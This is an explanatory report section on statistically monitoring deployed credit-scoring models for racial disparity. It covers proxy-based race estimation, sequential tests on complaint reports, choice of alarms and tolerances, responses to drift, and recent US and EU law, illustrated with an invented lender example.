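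Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, estimate each group's approval rate by regression. If an area where 10% of applicants belong to group B has a higher approval rate than one where 50% do, the regression uses the difference between the areas to estimate the gap between the groups. This works only if, within each group, the information used to predict membership is unrelated to approval.

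The invented lender example can show how the two approaches differ. Suppose the lender knows only that half its applicants have a 10% chance of belonging to group B and the other half a 50% chance. This proxy is weak, but it gives the correct group totals, with 600 of the 2,000 applicants in group B. A cut-off above 50% would place nobody in group B. The table gives the approval gap in percentage points. Its first two rows assume that each group's approval rate is the same in both halves.

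| | True gap | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| After Change 1 | 47 | 9 | 47 |
| At launch, if approval is 10 points lower for everyone in the second half | 18 | 7 | 38 |

With weighting, the measured gap never comes near the tolerance of 15 points under Change 1. Regression measures the gap correctly, but its monthly figures have a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with about 4 if the lender knew everyone's group. In the last row, the second half is also poorer, for example, and regression attributes that difference to group membership.

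This is why Fisher and colleagues, who work at the fair-lending vendor Stratyfy, leave out the address and predict race from the surname alone. They also adjust the starting probabilities for income. In a partly simulated test based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, their method's error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for weighting with standard probabilities. The surname still has to be unrelated to approval within each racial group, which the lender cannot check without knowing race.

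A more accurate proxy reduces the problem but does not remove it. Xin and colleagues study analyses that treat guessed race as true race. Each guessed group then includes some people from other groups, so its estimated effect is a mixture of several true effects. This mixing pulls disparities toward the majority group's figures even when most guesses are right. Errors that vary with a neighbourhood's wealth can have the opposite effect, and in North Carolina car insurance price data, the measured disparities were sometimes too small and sometimes too large. Fisher and colleagues cite a small-business lending study that found an approval gap of 1.4 points when weighting with BISG and 2.3 points when estimating race from photographs.

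A constant error in the proxy does not hide a change, as with the selection bias in hospital monitoring. In the table, the weighted gap triples after Change 1, and a chart that starts from the launch value of 3 points could detect the increase. The lender would have to keep the proxy and the method fixed, and it could not compare the result with a tolerance set for the true gap. A shift in where applicants live could also move the measured gap, even if nothing else had changed.

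### Reports from the people affected

Refused loan applicants have no repayment record, but they can file complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses such complaints in a sequential test of whether a group files more of the reports than expected from its share of the population.

Let μ⁰ be the group's share of everyone who dealt with the system, such as all loan applicants, and μ its share of the reports. The null hypothesis is that μ is at most β × μ⁰, where β is a factor chosen by whoever runs the database. The test is a betting test with one game per group. For each report that arrives, the group's wealth is multiplied by

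1 + λ(X − βμ⁰),

where X is 1 if the report comes from a member of the group and 0 otherwise, and the bet λ is between 0 and 1. The database flags a group when its wealth reaches the number of groups divided by α, which is the Bonferroni correction again. Dai and colleagues found that the correction delayed alarms only slightly. Of two groups over-represented by the same factor, the test can be expected to flag the larger one first.

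Being over-represented among reports is not the same as being harmed more often. To connect the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. By Bayes' rule,

μ / μ⁰ = (relative risk) × (the group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ the population's),

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the population's, then a group whose share of reports is at least β times its population share has a relative risk of at least β/b. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, meaning that the group over-reports by no more than a quarter, the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4. Its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average.

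These values happen to suit the invented lender. The harm is the refusal of a creditworthy applicant. At launch, this happens to 25% of group B's applicants and 18% of all applicants, a relative risk of 1.39. After Change 1, it happens to 55% and 27%, a relative risk of 2.04. If everyone harmed is equally likely to report, group B's share of the reports rises from 42% to 61%, above the limit of 1.75 × 30% = 52.5%. A test of group B alone at the 5% level, using the best constant bet, needs about 200 reports to detect this. If one in ten of those harmed complains, collecting that many takes just under four months, whereas a lottery among refused applicants needs a year before its first loans have final outcomes.

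An alarm can also give a lower bound on the group's own rate of harm, if we assume how often harmed and unharmed people report relative to the population's average reporting rate. Suppose the test flags a group at β = 1.5, and its harmed members report at twice the average rate and its unharmed members at the average rate. Then at least (1.5 − 1)/(2 − 1), or half, of the group must have been harmed.

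### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied the test to VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. They analysed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in order of arrival, comparing 29 age and sex groups at a false-alarm risk of 10%. With β at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it needed 80 and 302 reports, respectively. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected.

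The result is impressive but depends partly on hindsight, because the researchers knew to look for myocarditis. Doctors' case reports had raised the suspicion in early 2021, though, so a real monitor might have started the test at about the same time. The researchers could not test by race because the reports they analyzed did not include it.

The mortgage study is closer to the lender's problem. It uses 2019 applications to three large American lenders and counts a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reports existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them for about 183,000 refused applicants under three assumptions about who complains. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group.

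| Who reports | β = 1.2 | β = 1.4 | β = 1.6 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1,542 | 4,157 | 16,425 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1,073 | 2,714 | 9,977 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 718 | 1,688 | 4,629 |

Small increases in β multiply the number of reports needed, so Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low value and testing again with higher ones, which the always-valid guarantee permits. Alarms came soonest when applicants with weak finances did most of the reporting, but the group flagged first was then less severely harmed. At β = 1.8, its true relative risk averaged 1.76, against 1.98 when applicants with healthy finances did most of the reporting. A faster test that relies on a large-sample approximation needed only 271 reports at β = 1.6 when most reports came from applicants with weak finances. However,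 the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else.

A healthy debt-to-income ratio does not prove that somebody would have repaid. The study shows that reports can recover a disparity already visible in the lenders' own records. Whether they can reveal one that is not visible there depends on who complains. If the invented lender's refused applicants all complain equally often, whether or not they would have repaid, group B's share of the reports after Change 1 is its share of the refusals, 59%, which the lender already knows. Reports give the lender new information only if refused applicants who would have repaid are more likely to complain than those who would not. A regulator or campaign group without access to the records can still learn group B's share of the refusals from the reports.

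### Unequal reporting

The limit b on over-reporting comes from outside the data, like the limits on hidden differences between approved and refused applicants. Suppose an advocacy group runs a campaign in group B just after launch, and people in group B become twice as likely as those in group A to report each wrongful refusal. Group B's share of the reports rises to 59%, or 1.96 times its share of applicants, and the test raises an alarm although the model has not changed. Group B's report-to-incidence ratio is now 1.41 times the population's, more than the 1.25 the lender had allowed for.

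A missed disparity is harder to notice than a false alarm. Suppose group B's members are only half as likely to report as group A's, perhaps because they do not expect a complaint to help. After Change 1, they make up 44% of the reports, which is 1.47 times their share of applicants. The test with β at 1.75 will probably never raise an alarm, even though the lender refuses most of the group's creditworthy members. The assumption about over-reporting still holds in this case, but it protects only against false alarms.

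Under-reporting is likely in credit. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps between a harm and its entry in a public database, beginning with somebody noticing the harm and recognising an AI system as the cause. It gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes, a harm that never reaches the database. None of the residents has the resources to pursue a claim, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. A refused applicant also seldom knows how the lender treated others with similar finances, so has little reason to suspect a fault.

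How the database is run also matters. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts VAERS, whose staff look for patterns across reports, with a complaint database used to handle cases individually. If the lender answers complaints one by one and never counts them by group, it may correct a few dozen decisions without fixing the fault that caused them.

Even a doubtful alarm from reports can help the lender decide where to collect better evidence. The lender could raise refused applicants' chance of a loan in the lottery from 5% to 20% in the flagged group. The methods for lottery data allow this as long as the lender records the new probability. After Change 1, the lender would make 80 lottery loans a month in group B instead of 20. It would then reach the 185 loans needed to test the model's predicted default rate in a little over two months instead of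 nine.

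## Setting up a monitor and responding to an alarm

Few deployed systems come with a monitoring plan, even in medicine, where researchers developed many of the methods. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some makers may monitor without saying so. Dolin and colleagues say that clinicians mostly check models by hand and at irregular intervals, using averages that can hide a decline in one group of patients. They argue that tests with stated error rates should become standard, but their position paper leaves the shortage of labels as an open problem.

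Published experience with live sequential monitoring comes mainly from vaccine safety, where American and Korean teams test health records as they arrive. Researchers tried the fairness monitors in the earlier sections on past records, benchmark data and simulations, so a lender has little evidence to guide how it handles an alarm.

### Choosing the harm and the measure

The lender has to decide which harm to detect, because wrongful refusals and loans that people cannot repay show up in different records. The table gives the detection times from the earlier sections, counted from the day of the change. The charts allow one false alarm in ten years, and the tests on complaints and lottery loans have a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. Unless otherwise noted, the closure affects only loans granted after it.

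| Signal | Change 1 (faulty update) | Change 2 (employer's closure) |
|---|---|---|
| The update tried out on a past year's loans | Visible before the update goes live | Nothing |
| Gap in approval rates | Alarm after 6 days | Nothing |
| Default rate predicted from the scores | Falls from 7% to 4% at once, which looks like good news | Nothing |
| Complaints, if one in ten of those harmed complains | Alarm in just under 4 months | Nothing |
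| Group B behind on payments at month 3 | No alarm | Alarm after 7.7 months |
| Defaults as they happen, group B against group A | No alarm | About 8 months if existing borrowers lose their jobs too, otherwise over a year |
| Group B default by month 7 | No alarm | Alarm after 11 months |
| Group B default within 12 months | Over 18 months, on a chart for falling defaults | Alarm after 13.7 months |
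| Gap in 12-month default rates | No alarm | Over 18 months |
| Loans to 5% of refused applicants, chosen at random | Just over 12 months to show an excessive disparity, 21 to show that the model overstates risk | Almost nothing |

No single signal catches both changes early, so the lender needs at least one measure of its decisions and one of their outcomes. A reasonable minimum is to track the approval gap and each group's early missed payments and final defaults, and to run a small lottery. Staff can use the fast measures to decide where to look, then use the slow ones to check whether the extra refusals were justified or whether the missed payments turned into defaults.

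### Reference period and tolerance

The reference period is the stretch of data that counts as normal. It should cover a full year, since borrowing and repayment vary with the seasons, and its loans should be old enough to have final labels. It should also stay fixed. If the lender compared each month with the previous twelve, the reference approval rate for group B would fall from 67% to 50% in the six months after Change 1. After a year it would be 33%, and the lower rate would count as normal.

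Dolin and colleagues distinguish two ways to set a tolerance. Performance deviation testing checks whether performance has dropped by more than a set margin since before deployment, and specification threshold testing checks it against a fixed minimum. Applied to a disparity, the first limits how much the gap can grow, and the second sets a ceiling on it. A limit on growth is risky if the lender resets the baseline with every update. Suppose it allows each update to widen the approval gap by up to 3 points. Five updates that each add 2 points would all pass, and the gap would go from 13 points to 23. A ceiling of 15 prevents this, although the monitor would be slow to detect a small excess. A ceiling alone would let a gap of 3 points grow to 14 without an alarm, so it is worth setting both.

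Non-statisticians find it easier to discuss a tolerance as a number of applicants. Each point of the approval gap corresponds to six group B applicants a month. The gap was 13.3 points at launch, so the lender's ceiling of 15 points allows about ten more group B refusals a month.

### False alarms and who acts on them

The minimum set has six monitors. If each gives one false alarm in ten years, staff will see one about every 20 months. To restore an overall rate of one in ten years, the lender can tighten each monitor's alarm limit so that it gives one false alarm in 60 years. This delays detection of Change 1 in approvals by less than a day and of Change 2 in final defaults by about eight days. The delay is over three weeks for missed payments, where each loan provides less evidence.

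When outcomes are late, accepting more false alarms speeds up detection only slightly. Allowing one false alarm a year instead of one in ten years would let the chart of final defaults detect Change 2 about eleven days sooner, out of a delay of 13.7 months. Dolin and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between false alarms, delay, the number of labels and the number of subgroups, and say that whoever makes it should state their priorities openly.

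The lender also has to name someone who can stop the model. The approval monitor detects Change 1 after about 36 wrongful refusals, and six more occur each day until the model is stopped. A committee that takes a month to respond would add 180. The person who can stop the model should not be judged on loan losses alone, because Change 1 reduces losses.

### Finding the cause

The usual estimate of when a change began is the last point at which the CUSUM chart stood at zero, which can be long before the alarm. In the surgical nausea study, the chart began to rise months before its alarm. The lender should compare the estimated starting date with a log of model updates, new application forms, changes of cut-off and outside events. If the chart tracks defaults, the lender should look up the date on which it granted the loans.

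The frozen copy of the launch model does most of the remaining work. Staff run it beside the live model on the same applications and compare the results:

| Cause | Share of applicants in each frozen-model band | Live and frozen models | Approvals within a frozen-model band | Defaults within a frozen-model band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update (Change 1) | Same | Disagree | Change | Same |
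| Corrupted data feed | Changes | Agree | Same | May change |
| Different mix of applicants | Changes | Agree | Same | Same |
| New link between score and outcome (Change 2) | Same | Agree | Same | Change |
| New cut-off or staff practice | Same | Agree | Change | Same, unless staff use information outside the score |

A corrupted feed is easy to mistake for a new mix of applicants, because the frozen model receives the same bad data as the live one. If the feed recorded every postgraduate as having only a first degree, both models would give applicants higher risk scores. To rule this out, staff can re-enter a sample of applications from the original documents.

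Dolin and colleagues use the standard names for changes in the data. In covariate shift, the mix of applicants changes, but people with the same characteristics repay at the same rate as before. In concept drift, the mix of applicants stays the same, but they repay at different rates. In label shift, which Asiaee and Aryan analysed, there are more or fewer defaulters, but they look the same as before.

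To separate label shift from concept drift, an analyst can look at defaulters and repayers separately. At launch, 20 of the 28 group B borrowers who default each month (71%) are in the medium band. A label shift would leave that share unchanged. After Change 2 it is 40 of 48 (83%), so the link between score and outcome must have changed. This check needs labels, but the 80 or so defaults behind an alarm on the 12-month chart are roughly enough.

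If the cause is still unclear, the analyst can search all subgroups above a minimum size for the one whose performance has declined most. For Change 2, the search should find group B's medium band. The analyst should confirm the result on new cases, because the search can also pick out a subgroup that did worse by chance.

### Choosing a response

For Change 1, the lender should roll back to the launch model, which it can do in a day if it has kept a working copy. It should then invite back the people whom the updated model refused but the launch model would have approved. Pausing the updated model without a replacement would be much worse, because the lender would then refuse everybody.

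Rolling back the model does not fix Change 2, because the model has not changed since launch. Recalibration helps only if it corrects predictions for the applicants whose risk has changed. A single recalibration for both groups, like the one in Davis and colleagues' surgical study, would raise the medium band's predicted default rate from 10% to 13%, which is too high for group A and too low for group B, whose true rate is 20%. Recalibrating each group separately would be accurate, but it would make group membership an input to the decision, which American law prohibits for characteristics such as race and sex. It is better to base the correction on the actual cause, for example whether an applicant has just lost a job. The lender can then offer those applicants smaller loans without changing how it treats the rest of group B.

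When the evidence is doubtful, the lender can approve more refused applicants at random. Raising the chance of random approval only for group B might count as unequal treatment in the United States. The lender could instead raise it for everyone the live model refused but the frozen model would have approved. Under Change 1, that rule selects exactly the people the fault affects, and it doesn't use their group.

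Dolin and colleagues object to skipping the alarm and letting the model update itself continuously, as some developers would. They argue that such a model needs frequent labels, is hard to audit because it keeps changing, and can follow random fluctuations and widen gaps for under-represented groups. After Change 1, the lender makes no new loans to group B's medium band, so its model would have none to learn from.

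### How a response changes later data

Loans granted before the response keep maturing for a year after it. Suppose the lender acts on the missed-payments alarm 7.7 months after the closure and solves the problem. The 12-month chart still raises its own alarm at 13.7 months, because the loans maturing then were granted during the bad period. Staff who mistake that for a new failure might undo a correction that worked. The lender should therefore start a new chart with the first loan granted under the new policy and continue the old one until the earlier loans have matured.

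A response can also remove the evidence that would show when to reverse it. If the lender refuses group B's whole medium band after the closure, defaults fall to 4% and the chart stops raising alarms. If the workers then find new jobs, repayment records won't show it unless the lender still approves some applicants in that band by lottery. Payment holidays cause a different problem. Borrowers on a holiday miss no payments, so the early chart improves whether or not they will eventually repay.

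The approval chart can keep running through a model update because it compares the gap with a fixed tolerance, and its false-alarm guarantee holds for any model whose gap stays within that tolerance. A default chart built around the launch rate of 7% must restart if the lender changes whom it approves, because 7% is no longer the normal rate. The new policy will have no final labels for a year, so until then the lender can use the launch default rates within each frozen band as a provisional reference. A change in the definition of default, or in the proxy for group membership, also requires a new reference.

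Staff reset the chart to zero once they have dealt with the cause of an alarm. Resetting it at every routine model update would be a mistake, because the default chart needs 1.7 months of loans to detect Change 2. A lender that updated its model monthly and reset the chart each time would rarely see an alarm.

### The law in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice that lacks a sufficient justification. Disparity monitors mostly detect disparate impact. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a practice with a disproportionate negative effect could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the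 lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in a final rule of 22 April 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

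Suppose the fault in Change 1 works through a neutral-looking variable such as postcode. Under the old test, the lender would have had a weak defence, since the launch model served the same business need with far less harm. Under the new rule, an accidental fault is not a violation of the Act. The law is less clear if the lender sees the alarm and leaves the model running. The CFPB left the courts to decide what evidence is enough to prove discrimination.

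The CFPB argued mainly from the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under other laws that contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act, but the CFPB found no such phrase in the credit law. It noted that the old test rested only on legislative history. It also argued that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to weigh race and sex when they set policy, which may be unconstitutional, and discourages new models that could widen access to credit.

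Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents pointed out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in the 1971 case that established disparate impact, and that a 1976 Senate report allowed courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Under the Act, the extent to which a violation was intentional is also a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests to opponents that some violations are unintentional. They also argue that intent is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims, though the CFPB considers their reasoning thin, and two others have assumed without deciding that the claims are possible.

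The rule remains in force while two lawsuits challenge it. Two non-profit groups and two fair-lending consultancies filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. In their complaint, National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they accuse the CFPB of breaking with fifty years of consistent authority. They also call the rule invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director was appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

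Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so they remain possible for mortgages, and many states allow them too. A legal briefing on Mondaq advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

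The four-fifths rule offers a lender little protection. The old credit commentary contained no percentage, so a ratio above 0.8 was never a guaranteed defence. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. It declined, saying that the answer would be too detailed for a regulation and that it does not administer the other laws concerned. The CFPB's rule therefore does not forbid this monitoring, but it does not protect lenders that do it either.

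### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, under a documented plan. A lender that builds a model for its own use counts as a provider. A lender that buys a model must monitor it and suspend its use if the lender has reason to think the model endangers people's fundamental rights. The Act does not specify a tolerance or a false-alarm rate.

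These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes credit models.

The amendment also changes what data a monitor may use. EU data protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnic origin and health, which makes it hard to measure disparities by those characteristics. According to the law firm Cobalt, a new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems and others to use such data to detect and correct bias. The privacy professionals' association IAPP notes that the processing must be strictly necessary, so a lender would have to show that less sensitive data would not be enough. The weak proxy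 described earlier would support the lender's case, since weighting by that proxy missed most of the gap after Change 1. It would still have to ask applicants for the information, and some would decline.
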